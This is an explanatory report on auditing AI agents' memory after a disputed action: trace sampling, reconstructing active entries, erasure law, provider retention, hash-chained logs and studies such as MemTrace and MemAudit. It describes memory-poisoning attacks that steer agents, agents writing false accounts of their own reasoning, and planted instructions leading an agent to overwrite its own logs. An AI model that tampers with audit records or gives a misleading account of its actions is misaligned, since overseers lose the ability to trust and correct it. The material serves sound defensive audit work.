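Even a well-instrumented run may have no stored trace, because companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A tenth of all runs gives a good estimate of the average response time, but an audit needs the trace of one particular run. If the shop keeps a random 10 percent of its traces, there is a 10 percent chance that it still has the refund trace.

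In head sampling, the software decides whether to keep a trace when the trace begins, before the agent has done anything. A common method keeps the trace if its random identifier, read as a number, falls below a cutoff. Services that apply the same rule to the same identifier make the same decision, so they keep or drop the whole trace. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that instrumentation should supply when a model-call span starts because they can matter for sampling: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. These fields don't indicate whether the agent is about to pay out 180 euros.

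In tail sampling, the software collects the spans first and decides whether to keep the trace once it seems complete. It can keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long. In the refund run, the agent searched memory, approved the refund and finished without an error or unusual delay, so those rules would discard the trace. The shop would need a rule that keeps every trace in which the agent called the refund tool. Tail sampling also has to wait for the last span, which is difficult when a run lasts for hours.

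Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, counts it as an advantage that spans from AI software pass automatically through a company's existing sampling and redaction rules. These rules run in the Collector, an OpenTelemetry program that receives telemetry and forwards it. This helps the team that runs the monitoring, but the rules may not have been chosen with agents in mind. A sampling rule written years ago for web traffic could now be deleting the traces of nine out of ten agent runs.

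Sampling does even more damage to a history built from spans. The run that created m2 and the run that changed it belong to different traces. At a 10 percent sampling rate, the chance that both are kept is 1 percent. If only the first is kept, the history shows a 200-euro limit that never changed, with no sign that anything is missing.

A missing memory search can be just as hard to notice. Each span records its parent, the operation that started it, so a missing parent can be detected from its children. But a memory search often has no children, so if a filter drops only that span, the trace looks the same as one from a run that never searched memory. Spans can also be lost when a program exits before sending them, which is why Latitude tells developers of short scripts to force transmission before exiting.

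The shop can avoid most of this by exempting its agents from sampling, or at least those that can pay out money. If that costs too much, the harness can write the list of active entries to a separate log that doesn't pass through the Collector. At 100 bytes per model call, 1,000 runs of ten calls each would produce 1 MB of log data a day.

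## Working back when memory has changed

When a company has kept neither the prompt nor a record of the search, an investigator may be tempted to run the old search again and take its results as the answer. This is *re-run retrieval*, and it queries the memory store as it is now. If the refund shop repeats its query of 3 March on 20 March, with the same settings, it gets a different list:

| Rank | Search on 3 March | Same search on 20 March |
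|---|---|---|
| 1 | m2, "Refund limit is 200 euros" | m4, "Escalate refunds over 100 euros" |
| 2 | m3, the customer's plan | m2, "Refund limit is 50 euros" |
| 3 | m1, the contact preference | m1, the contact preference |

Neither active entry comes back in its original wording. Entry m3 is missing, and m2 now gives the limit as 50 euros. Only m1 is the same in both days' results, and the harness left it out of the prompt.

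### Why a repeated search returns different entries

This list results from the shop editing m2, deleting m3 and adding m4. The new entry took first place because it closely matches a query about refunds. If the shop had written two new refund rules since 3 March instead of one, m1 would also have dropped out of the results, even though nobody had changed it.

Merging entries can produce text that no model had at the time of the run. Suppose the memory software combined m1 and m5 on 15 March into one entry, "Prefers email; complained about a late delivery". A search on 20 March could return that entry. If the software had kept m1's identifier and creation date, the result would not show that the wording dated only from 15 March.

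Search results can change even when the text of every entry stays the same. For example, a new embedding model may score similarity differently, so an entry that ranked second under the old model could rank sixth. Reproducing the original search requires the old model, which an outside supplier may have withdrawn.

Large stores often use approximate search, because comparing a query with every vector would take too long. In one common design, the index links each vector to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the closest matches, occasionally missing one. Which entries it misses depends on the links, and these depend on the order in which entries arrived and on random choices during the build, so the search may miss different entries after a rebuild. If a search finds each of the three best matches 95 percent of the time, and the misses are independent, it finds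 all three about 86 percent of the time (0.95³).

Some stores also rank entries by how recently or how often the agent used them. Suppose a store lowers an entry's score by 4 percent for each day without use. Over the 17 days from 3 to 20 March, an unused entry's score would fall to 0.96¹⁷, or about half, of its earlier value. Entry m1, which scored 0.58, would now score 0.29 and miss the shop's threshold of 0.3. In such a store, an investigator's own search may count as a use of the entries it returns and change their scores, so it is safer to search a copy.

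Re-running a search is more informative on a restored store. If the shop replays its change log up to 3 March and still has the old embedding model and settings, it can rebuild the index and query the entries that existed then. It can test this method on searches from the same week whose results it logged. If the restored system reproduces 190 of 200 logged results, the shop can place considerable trust in its results for an unlogged search. However, these would predict only which entries the search returned, not which entries were active.

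### Active, possible or excluded

When records are incomplete, an investigator can sort the candidate versions of entries into three groups. The candidates are versions because m2 has two wordings. Each version starts out as possible, and the investigator moves it only when evidence justifies the change.

| Group | Evidence that puts a version there |
|---|---|
| Shown active | Its text in a saved prompt; the harness's list of included entries; a matching hash; a token count that only one combination fits |
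| Possible | The store held it at the time, or a search returned it, and nothing settles whether it reached the prompt |
| Excluded | Someone created it after the model call; the complete prompt doesn't contain it; a token count leaves no room for it |

A gap in the records doesn't rule out any entry. If the search log is blank for an afternoon, the agent may not have searched, or the log may have failed, so any entry in the store could still have been active. When evidence does rule out an entry, it does so only for the calls it covers.

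Suppose the shop has lost the refund prompt and the search record. It still has the change log, the agent's standing instructions, the conversation with the customer, and a trace with token counts but no text.

1. **Creation dates.** Entry m4 and the 50-euro wording of m2 are both later than the refund, so both are excluded.
2. **Store history.** Replaying the change log to 3 March leaves m1, m2 in its 200-euro wording, m3 and m5 as possible.
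3. **Token count.** The trace gives 1,843 input tokens for the call that approved the refund. Tool definitions took 600 of them, which leaves a logged input of 1,243 tokens for instructions, conversation and memory. The instructions and conversation account for 1,200, so memory took the remaining 43.

The four possible entries can form 16 combinations, with these totals:

| Entries in the prompt | Total tokens |
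|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One | m1: 12; m5: 15; m2: 20; m3: 23 |
| Two | m1 and m5: 27; m1 and m2: 32; m1 and m3: 35; m2 and m5: 35; m3 and m5: 38; **m2 and m3: 43** |
| Three | m1, m2 and m5: 47; m1, m3 and m5: 50; m1, m2 and m3: 55; m2, m3 and m5: 58 |
| All four | 70 |

Only m2 and m3 add up to 43. The sorting therefore changes as follows:

| Version | After dates and store history | After the token count |
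|---|---|---|
| m1 | Possible | Excluded from this call |
| m2, 200 euros | Possible | Shown active |
| m2, 50 euros | Excluded | Excluded |
| m3 | Possible | Shown active |
| m4 | Excluded | Excluded |
| m5 | Possible | Excluded from this call |

The shop needs the token count to show that m2 reached the prompt, and the change log to show which wording it had. The two wordings differ only in the amount and probably have the same number of tokens, so the count can't distinguish them. The shop should also state that the finding assumes the other 1,800 tokens are correct and that nothing else added text to the prompt.

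### How a token count can mislead

A small error in counting the known part of the prompt can lead the investigator to choose the wrong entries. Harnesses usually put a heading above the memory block and a bullet or line break before each entry. Suppose this formatting took 8 tokens and the investigator forgot to count it. If the prompt contained m1 and m3, which take 35 tokens, the investigator would have 43 tokens to explain, which is the length of m2 and m3 together. The investigator would name those two entries, and the shop would believe that the agent's prompt included a 200-euro limit when it included no limit.

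Providers can add tokens too, such as markers between messages or instructions for a built-in tool. Token counts also differ between models, because each model family may tokenize text differently. Even with the right tokenizer, joining two texts can change the tokens at the boundary. So it is better to pass each candidate combination through the harness's own template and count the tokens in the finished prompt than to add up separate counts.

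If the total is still uncertain, the investigator can accept a range of totals and look for entries that appear in every combination that fits. With an error of up to 4 tokens either way, memory took between 39 and 47 tokens. Two combinations fit that range, m2 with m3 and m2 with m1 and m5. Both contain m2, so it still counts as shown active, while m1, m3 and m5 go back to possible. With an error of up to 5 tokens, m3 with m5 also fits, so m2 becomes merely possible too.

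The method quickly becomes less useful as the store grows. Forty entries form 780 pairs. If each entry takes between 10 and 30 tokens, a pair's total can take only 41 values, so each total matches 19 pairs on average. Sets of three add another 9,880 possibilities. The token count becomes useful again if a search record narrows the candidates to a handful.

### Asking the agent what it remembered

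Asking the agent why it paid the refund may not show which memory entries were active during the run. An agent that receives the question on 20 March gets its memory from the store of 20 March, and may answer coherently that the limit is 50 euros. The question can also supply the answer: a model may say yes when asked whether it had considered the 200-euro limit, because the question put that limit in its prompt.

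The model's answer about which entries were active is somewhat better evidence if the original conversation is still in its input, because the model can quote from it. But then the investigator can read the conversation directly. Memory that the harness added to the system instructions for a single turn may no longer be in that conversation.

Any account the agent writes may be unreliable, even one written during the run. Darinor warns that a compromised agent, or one working from poisoned context, "writes its own alibi with perfect confidence". Someone who planted a false refund rule in the store could also have planted an instruction not to mention it. An agent's answer can still provide a lead. If it mentions a sentence that appears in neither the question nor the current store, the investigator should search older versions of the store for it. The agent should not have write access to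 memory during the interview, because it may save the investigator's questions as new entries.

### Erasure and the duty to keep logs

The law sometimes requires a company to delete evidence. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the *Right to erasure* (2016), entitles people to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on any of several grounds, for example if the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose.

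Suppose m3 disappeared on 12 March because the customer made such a request. Deleting the entry from the store may not be enough, since saved prompts, search records, the change log and snapshots can all contain the same sentence. The request would not cover m2, because a refund limit that applies to the whole shop isn't data about the customer. The shop can therefore keep m2, which is the entry that matters most to its investigation.

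The EU's AI Act imposes an opposite duty for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers, the companies that develop the systems, must keep any logs under their control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Financial institutions subject to certain EU governance rules must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

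None of these three duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety legislation in Annex I. Most systems in use before the relevant date will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk anyway, though an agent that assessed people's creditworthiness would be more likely to be.

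The AI Act makes allowance for data-protection law, which reduces the conflict between them. The six-month minimum applies unless other law provides otherwise, and both articles specifically mention data-protection law. The amended Act also states that, apart from two provisions, it doesn't affect the GDPR. The GDPR doesn't mention the AI Act, but it has a general exception that may cover required logs. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* that the right to erasure doesn't apply where a company needs the data to comply with a legal obligation.

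So the outcome may depend on whether the required log must contain the memory's text. Article 12 doesn't mention memory entries. It requires logging events that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Its requirements are more specific only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must identify the reference database and the input that produced a match. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, and advises basing the choice on the risk assessment and the system's purpose. On that reading, a log with m3's identifier, version and time could often satisfy the Act after the text is gone.

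*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A regulator who agreed could expect companies to log more than identifiers. But the missing information the paper describes is about how people and the system worked together, and a company could record much of that without keeping a customer's erased memory.

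A dispute may justify keeping the text itself. DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, quotes the GDPR's exception for data that a company needs for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". If the customer sued over the refund, the shop could argue that it needed the entries behind the decision. The argument is weak for m3, because the customer's plan seems to have little to do with the limit. It would be even weaker as a reason to keep every customer's memory in case somebody sues.

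The amended Act also lets the European Commission's AI Office order a company to keep any data the office considers necessary for checking compliance, including data the company would routinely delete. This power covers, among others, most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It does not apply to a shop that only uses such a system.

### What a deletion marker preserves

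A deletion marker, also known as a tombstone, is a record that stays behind when a company erases an entry. For m3, it might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and version | m3, version 1 | Recognising the entry in search records and prompt lists |
| Time in the store | 10 February to 12 March | Treating it as possible for 3 March |
| Length | 23 tokens | Including it in a token count |
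| Reason and requester | Erasure request, handled by staff account 6 | Distinguishing a lawful deletion from a cover-up |
| Text | – | Nothing; the wording is lost |

With this marker, the shop can still show that memory took 43 tokens, all from m2 and m3, though it can no longer show what m3 contained. Without the marker, the candidates would be m1, m2 and m5, and no combination of their token counts adds up to 43. From the mismatch, the investigator could tell that an entry was missing or a count was wrong, but not which.

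Markers are also useful after a crash. If the shop restores an old snapshot, m3 comes back with it, and the list of markers shows which entries to erase again.

A marker may itself count as personal data if it is linked to the customer's account, so the shop should keep few fields and set an expiry date. A plain hash of such a short text would offer little privacy. The shop can make it safer by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, storing the string beside the text, and erasing both together. The hash can confirm the wording until they are erased, after which nobody can test a guess against it.

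### How long providers keep copies

If a company has lost its copy of a prompt, the model provider may still have one. Darinor describes the provider's retention period as separate from the company's, and the company controls only its own.

The default periods for the main developer services appear in documentation from OpenAI and in Anthropic's *API and data retention*:

| Service | Content | Default period |
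|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI Responses API | Stored responses | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI conversation objects | Conversation items | Until someone deletes them |
| Anthropic API, most models | Prompts and outputs | Not retained |
| Anthropic API, "Covered Models" | Prompts and outputs | 30 days |
| Anthropic Managed Agents | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |

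A copy kept for 30 days would still be available to the refund shop on 20 March, 17 days after the run. It would be gone after 2 April, so a complaint in mid-April would come too late. Thirty days is also far short of the AI Act's six months, so a deployer that needs logs for that long should keep its own.

Even if the provider has a copy, the customer may not be able to get it. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs to enforce its own policies. Anthropic has had a 30-day retention rule since 9 June 2026 for its Covered Models, which are its Mythos-class models and others that it designates as similarly capable. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule exists to detect misuse, and that by default no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations.

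For other models, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, whereas its developer documentation says that it doesn't retain them by default. Either way, an investigator shouldn't count on Anthropic having a copy. However, the company may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it.

Contracts and product choices can shorten or lengthen these periods. Under OpenAI's zero-data-retention option, the Responses API doesn't store responses even if a request asks it to. Anthropic offers a similar arrangement, but customers need special permission to use its Covered Models under it. By default, Claude Code session transcripts available to organisations through Anthropic's Compliance API last six years. OpenAI keeps logs on its enterprise compliance platform for only 30 days and tells customers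 who need them for longer to download them continuously.

Google gives developers their own logs, which run from the user's request to the model's response. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, logging is on by default for the Interactions API, and for the Generate Content API in projects created from 26 October 2026. A shop with an older project would have to turn it on for the Generate Content API. Google keeps its abuse-monitoring logs separately. Willison (2024), in *Preview*, quotes a notice in which Google said it would keep those logs for 55 days, starting in December 2024, though that period may have changed since.

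### Hash-chained logs

Someone who wants to hide a mistake can also alter a log. Darinor recommends giving the agent's software a credential that can add records but cannot read, change or delete them. The agent's tools should also have no access to the log. If the shop's agent could write to the log's database through a tool, a planted instruction might lead it to overwrite the record of its own searches.

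A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Each record contains the hash of the record before it:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(record *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

halo-record, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, builds such chains for AI agents. It takes a new record, adds the previous record's hash, arranges the fields in a standard format and hashes the result. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses 64 zeros. Anyone can verify the chain by recomputing every hash, without a password or key.

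Suppose the shop's log has three records for the refund:

1. The search returned m2, m3 and m1.
2. The harness placed m2 and m3 in the prompt.
3. The agent paid 180 euros.

If an employee later removes m2 from record 2, the record no longer matches its stored hash. Correcting that hash breaks the link to record 3, which contains the old hash. The employee would have to recompute the hashes of record 2 and every later record.

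A person who controls the whole log can edit a record and rebuild the chain, because the calculation needs no secret. The project's documentation nevertheless claims that a chain held by its own operator proves that nobody edited or reordered the records, and admits only that it cannot prove the records are complete. When brian_kuan presented the package in *Show HN*, commenters correctly objected that an operator who can delete a bad day's records and rebuild the chain can also edit a record and rebuild it. A chain kept entirely in-house therefore reveals only changes by people who cannot or do not recompute it.

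The remedy is to periodically send the number of records and the latest hash to an outside witness. If the witness received "3 records" and the hash of record 3 on the evening of 3 March, the shop could no longer change any of those records unnoticed, because a rebuilt chain would end in a different hash. The witness never receives the records themselves, so it learns nothing about the customer. But the customer has to trust the witness. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* points out that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the customer.

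Even a trusted witness cannot detect that a record was never written. If the harness had skipped record 2 because of a bug, the chain would have two valid records, and the witness would have confirmed that there were two. Kuan argues that customers would notice a missed delivery to the witness. A missed delivery would reveal that the recorder had stopped, but not that it had omitted one record among hundreds. An operator can also delete a record before the next delivery, so with daily deliveries the operator has up to a day to do this.

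The shop can find missing records by checking the log against outside sources, comparing the number of refunds with its payment system and the number of model calls with the provider's bill. Numbering the steps of each run also helps. If the record of step 4 is lost, the log skips from step 3 to step 5, provided the harness assigned the numbers before the recorder failed.

Hash chains need care when formats and laws change. The developers of waxseal, another package for such logs, describe a system that added fields to its hashing rule without recording which version of the rule each row used. Every old row then failed verification, as if someone had tampered with the entire history. Darinor advises storing the versions of the record format, the harness and the model with every record.

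If the chain contained memory text, erasing m3's wording would change the record's hash and cause a similar break. halo-record stores a hash and a redacted summary instead of raw inputs, although its redaction works by matching common patterns and could miss a personal detail. A company can do the same for memory by keeping identifiers, versions and hashes in the chain and the text in a separate store where the company can erase it.

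*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for chained agent logs, with optional digital signatures. Its mandatory fields cover the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and a level of trust. A company that adopted it for memory audits would probably have to add the list of active entries.

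## What studies of memory tracing have measured

None of the experiments described here directly measured how accurately someone can recover the entries that were active in a past run. In some, researchers gave software a complete trace of a failed run and asked it to find the faulty step. The refund shop would face the same task even if it still had every prompt, every search result and every version of every entry. It could name the active entries at once, but it would still have to work out which step led the agent to pay 180 euros. In other experiments, researchers removed entries from memory to see whether the agent's behaviour changed, or planted faults and compared the logs that revealed them.

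### Finding the fault in a complete trace

*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from four memory systems. The simplest kept as much of the conversation as fitted in a 32,000-token window. Another cut the conversation into chunks and searched them. The other two, Mem0 and EverMemOS, used a language model to extract entries from the conversation. All four processed long synthetic conversations and answered questions about them, making 1,514 errors in total.

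The researchers added tracing statements to each system's source code to record what happened. The resulting graph has two kinds of node. A *variable* is a piece of data, such as a message, a memory entry, a list of search results or a prompt. An *operation* is a step that takes some variables and produces others, such as a model call, a search or a filter. Arrows connect each operation to its inputs and outputs. An edited entry gets a new node for each version, so the graph preserves the old wording. On average, a graph has about 2,260 nodes and 3,610 arrows, and each system's logs exceed a million tokens.

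In a graph of the refund run, arrows would lead from the 200-euro wording of m2 to the search, from the search results to the token budget, and from there to the prompt and the decision. An investigator could find the active entries by following the arrows backwards from the prompt. The benchmark therefore supplies the information that an investigator with incomplete records is trying to recover, and tests whether software can use it to explain a failure.

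The software has to find the *earliest decisive faulty operation*. An operation is a candidate if it meets three conditions:

1. Its output was wrong.
2. Every operation upstream of it worked correctly.
3. Correcting its output, and assuming that every later operation then worked perfectly, would have led to the right answer.

If *D* is the set of operations that meet these conditions and *t*ₒ is the time at which operation *o* ran, the answer is the earliest member of the set:

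*o*\* = arg min *t*ₒ, for *o* in *D*

Suppose a manager told the shop's agent on 1 March that the refund limit was now 50 euros, and the memory software failed to extract anything from the message. On 3 March the search returned the 200-euro entry, the harness put it in the prompt, and the model approved the refund. Each step worked correctly with the data it had. The earliest decisive fault is the failed extraction, because an agent that had the new limit would have refused the refund. The list of active entries, m2 and m3, would be accurate but wouldn't reveal this fault, because the entry for the new limit was never written. If the manager had never sent the message, the graph might contain no faulty operation.

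The third condition is hypothetical, because Deng and colleagues didn't replay the corrected runs. Repairing an early step could mean repeating hundreds of later interactions, any of which could fail for a different reason. Five of the researchers labelled the failures by hand, with three working independently on each case. They collected 40 failures from each system, 160 in total. While collecting them, they excluded 67 cases in which the dataset's question or answer was at fault, and 3 in which an automatic judge had rejected an acceptable answer.

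Even people who knew the systems well found the labelling difficult. In the first round, pairs of annotators disagreed on between 3 and 46 percent of the cases they shared. A majority vote or a discussion settled the disagreements. The labelling software also showed annotators an automatic tool's guess as guidance, which may have biased some labels towards that guess.

### Three ways to search the trace

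The researchers gave a language model three ways to find the fault.

The model received the log all at once, as a single text. The researchers kept only the last 600,000 tokens because the logs were too long.

To explore the graph, the software first looked for up to eight messages that best matched the question and the correct answer. The model started with the earliest message and inspected every operation that had used or produced it. If an operation looked correct, the model added its relevant outputs to a list of at most 16 items, then moved on to the earliest item on the list. It stopped when it found a fault or after 200 steps.

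The software removed the arrows and turned each operation into a block of text, in chronological order. The model could then search these blocks for words or patterns, much as a coding agent searches a codebase.

With GPT-5.4 as the model, the results were:

| Method | Correct operation | Correct type of error | Tokens per case | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the log at once | 18.75% | 51.88% | 1.17 million | 0.9 minutes |
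| Exploring the graph | 38.13% | 54.38% | 1.88 million | 4.1 minutes |
| Searching the text | 46.25% | 53.75% | 0.30 million | 1.0 minute |

Even the best method named the wrong operation in more than half of the cases, although the trace contained the right one. The three methods differed much less in how accurately they identified the type of error, which could be a failure to extract, update, delete, retrieve or use information. The type alone is of limited use for an audit, because the shop can know that a retrieval failed without knowing which search failed or why.

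The first row probably understates what a model could do with the whole log. If the fault was in the part that the researchers cut off, the model could not find it. The comparison therefore measures the effect of truncation as well as that of the reading method.

Accuracy also varied widely between memory systems. The next table gives the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 named the correct operation:

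| Memory system | Log at once | Graph | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation kept in the window | 0% | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| Searchable chunks | 52.5% | 65.8% | 87.5% |
| Mem0 | 5.0% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| EverMemOS | 17.5% | 7.5% | 35.0% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the pattern to where each method looks. A model that can search the text tends to search for words from the correct answer, which takes it to the end of the run. That works well for the searchable chunks and EverMemOS, where retrieval and the final answer caused many of the failures. A model that explores the graph starts from the original message and moves forward, so it is better at finding information that the software lost early. With only 40 cases per system, though, some gaps are small, and on Mem0 the two methods differ by fewer than two cases.

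The ranking of the methods also depended on the model. With the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, text search fell from first place to last, at 9.38 percent, and graph exploration led with 14.17 percent. GPT-4.1 mini was more easily misled by entries that resembled the evidence but didn't contain it. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may do better than either.

### What the searcher already knew

Investigators often know how their system works and may know which message contained the missing information. Deng and colleagues tested how much each kind of knowledge helps, excluding the system that kept the conversation in its context window. Without either, graph exploration with GPT-5.4 found the correct operation in 44.17 percent of the remaining cases. A short description of the memory system alone raised this to 45.83 percent, the relevant source messages alone raised it to 54.17 percent, and both together raised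 it to 58.33 percent.

The benchmark is easier than a real investigation in one respect, because graph exploration uses the correct answer to choose its starting points. In the shop's case, people may not agree on what the correct answer was. When the software searched with the question and the correct answer, its first eight results included 70.3 percent of the relevant source messages, compared with 59.5 percent for the question alone and 62.2 percent for the question plus the system's own wrong answer. The researchers did not measure how this difference affected the accuracy of the final diagnosis.

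The benchmark also assumes that each failure has a single decisive fault. If the software had failed to extract the new limit from the manager's message, and the harness had also cut an instruction to check with a manager, correcting either mistake might have stopped the refund. In other cases, both faults would have to be corrected. Deng and colleagues describe how to extend their definition to such cases but leave the tests to later work.

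An imperfect method can still help developers who study many failures together. The researchers used the method to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, and Mem0's score on seven test conversations rose from 59.08 to 66.70 percent. When they rewrote the prompts without first locating the faults, the score fell to 44.73 percent. A developer can tolerate wrong diagnoses if the overall pattern is right, but the shop needs the correct diagnosis of one refund.

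Mem0's failures also show why an investigator needs old versions of entries. According to the report that GPT-5.4 wrote from the diagnoses, one update moved an event from August to October. In another, a note that the user had a new tennis racket from a sports store became a note about working on their tennis game with a new racket, which lost the place of purchase. The report may contain errors, since it relies on the same imperfect method.

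### Removing an entry to test its effect

An intervention can test whether an entry affected the behaviour. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose memory contained entries an attacker had planted through ordinary conversations. The planted entries led the agent to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly in one task, and in the other led a shopping agent to buy a product the attacker had chosen.

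The method starts from a harmful result and gives each entry two scores. The influence score comes from removing the entry and running the agent again:

influence(*m*) = *h*(original result) − *h*(result without *m*)

Here *h* is 1 if the result was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. For each harmful result under investigation, the software removes an entry and scores it 1 if the harm disappears and 0 if the harm remains. It then adds up the entry's scores.

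The software computes the anomaly score without running the agent. It compares each entry with others on similar subjects and adds up the contradictions, giving more weight to closer matches. It then rescales both scores and combines them, with a weight of 0.6 for influence and 0.4 for anomaly. The researchers deleted the entries with the highest combined scores and repeated the tasks.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The planted entries made up 20 percent of the store in the question task and 15 percent in the shopping task. All methods deleted the same number of entries.

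| Task and model | Before | Most-retrieved entries deleted | Influence only | Anomaly only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 67.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o mini | 50.0 | 52.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0 | 73.0 | 28.0 | 49.0 | 10.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 69.2 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o mini | 80.0 | 77.2 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
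| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 66.2 | 45.6 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

These figures measure whether the attack still worked after the deletion. They don't show how many of the deleted entries were planted and how many were harmless. An investigator who had to identify the responsible entries would need both numbers.

The results also depend heavily on the weight. At 0.6, between 0 and 10 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 19 to 40 percent at 0.4 or 0.8. Tan and colleagues don't describe choosing the weight on separate data, so it may fit these tasks better than others. Their results for DeepSeek on the question task are also inconsistent. The main results give 10 percent after the audit, but a later comparison gives 0 percent for the same share of planted entries.

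The method failed more often when the attacker had planted more entries. When planted entries made up 25 percent of the store, between 40 and 70 percent of attacks on the question task succeeded after the audit. On the shopping task, at least 80 percent succeeded when planted entries made up 24 percent. Tan and colleagues attribute this to planted entries that support one another. If two entries lead to the same harmful result, removing only one of them doesn't change the result, so both get an influence score of 0. Planted entries also no longer stand out as contradictions when many neighbouring entries are consistent with them.

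The same could happen with harmless entries. If the refund prompt had contained two entries with the 200-euro limit, the agent might have paid with either one removed and refused only with both removed. Testing every combination solves this for a handful of entries, but ten active entries form 1,023 combinations.

### What a removal test needs

Language models can give different results for the same input, so a single replay can mislead. Suppose the shop's agent approves such refunds four times out of five, whatever its memory contains. A replay without m2 has a 20 percent chance of ending in a refusal, which would wrongly suggest that m2 had mattered. If the shop replays the run once without each of the two active entries, the chance of at least one false result is 36 percent (1 − 0.8²). Adding up scores over many harmful results, as Tan and colleagues do, reduces this problem, but the shop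 has only one refund to study. It could run the agent 50 times with m2 and 50 times without it, but a difference of up to about 16 percentage points could still be due to chance.

The test should also change only one thing. If the shop removes m2 from the restored store and repeats the whole search, the results are m3 and m1, which together take 35 tokens and fit in the 50-token allowance. The new prompt then loses m2 but also gains m1. To test m2 alone, the shop should delete that line from the saved prompt. Tan and colleagues could remove entries from the logged results in the question task, where the identifiers of the retrieved entries were available. The shopping task didn't provide these identifiers, so the software repeated the search after each removal.

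MemAudit relies on still having the original query, the harmful result, the memory store and a runnable agent at the time of the audit. If the list of retrieved entries is missing, Tan and colleagues say the same search mechanism can reconstruct it. This re-run retrieval worked in their experiment because nobody changed the store between the attack and the audit, unlike in the refund shop. They acknowledge that their method may rank the wrong entries if the system didn't log what it retrieved.

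### Why an active entry need not be a cause

As a comparison, Tan and colleagues deleted the entries that the agent retrieved most often, and between 52 and 77 percent of attacks still succeeded. This shows that retrieval can be a poor guide to causes. Many of the deleted entries had presumably been in the agent's prompts repeatedly without contributing to the harm. The evidence is indirect, because an entry that is common across all runs can still be missing from the run in question.

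Deng and colleagues found more direct evidence. In all four of their memory systems, the model sometimes gave a wrong answer even though the retrieved text contained everything it needed. Other failures occurred because the software had never written the necessary entry or the search had missed it, so no list of active entries could include it.

Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from events that influenced it, and point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. In the refund case, the 200-euro limit supports a payment of 180 euros, and would do so even if the agent had ignored the limit and paid because the customer was upset.

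### Planted faults and different logs

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, asked which records an investigator needs to find a fault. They divided the harness's work into eight kinds of information transfer, including writing to memory and assembling the prompt. Their software records every transfer, with hashes of its input and output, source labels, and a link to the previous record.

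Researchers tested a memory tracing method on 240 short agent runs. Half were harmless, and the other half each contained one of six kinds of planted fault, with 20 runs of each kind. For example, a summary dropped one of the user's conditions, or a merged memory entry lost the note that limited how the agent could use it. They compared the method's records with OpenTelemetry spans and with a log of tool calls.

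| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The fixed checks compare hashes, identifiers and permissions without calling a model. They missed only the summaries that left out a condition but kept every identifier, and detecting most of these required a model.

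When the researchers removed the links between pieces of text from the full records, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 98.3 to 48.3 percent, the largest drop from removing any one group of fields. For the shop, the equivalent would be a log that recorded the search, the prompt and the refund, but not that the words in the prompt had come from m2.

The 98.3 percent here and the 46.25 percent in Deng and colleagues' benchmark aren't directly comparable. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults of the kinds their transfer records were designed to catch, whereas Deng and colleagues collected failures that occurred on their own. The OpenTelemetry comparison is also narrow, because the spans Shah and Kathrotia describe hold timestamps, component roles and tool-call identifiers. Spans that also captured the text of prompts and memory might have revealed more. Shah and Kathrotia call for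 tests with live models and in production systems.

Recording each transfer took little storage or time in these runs. A record averaged 524 bytes, and most kinds took between 12 and 22 microseconds to make. The record for prompt assembly is the most useful for finding active entries, because it includes hashes of the recalled memories and the decisions to admit them. It is close to the harness's own list of active entries, but the experiment tested using the records to locate faults, not to recover that list.

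Shah and Kathrotia also cite other researchers' tests of software that compacts long conversations. The summaries kept on average only 17 percent of the conditions that users had set, so an investigator reading a saved prompt shouldn't assume that a rule from memory survived compaction just because the summary covers the same conversation.

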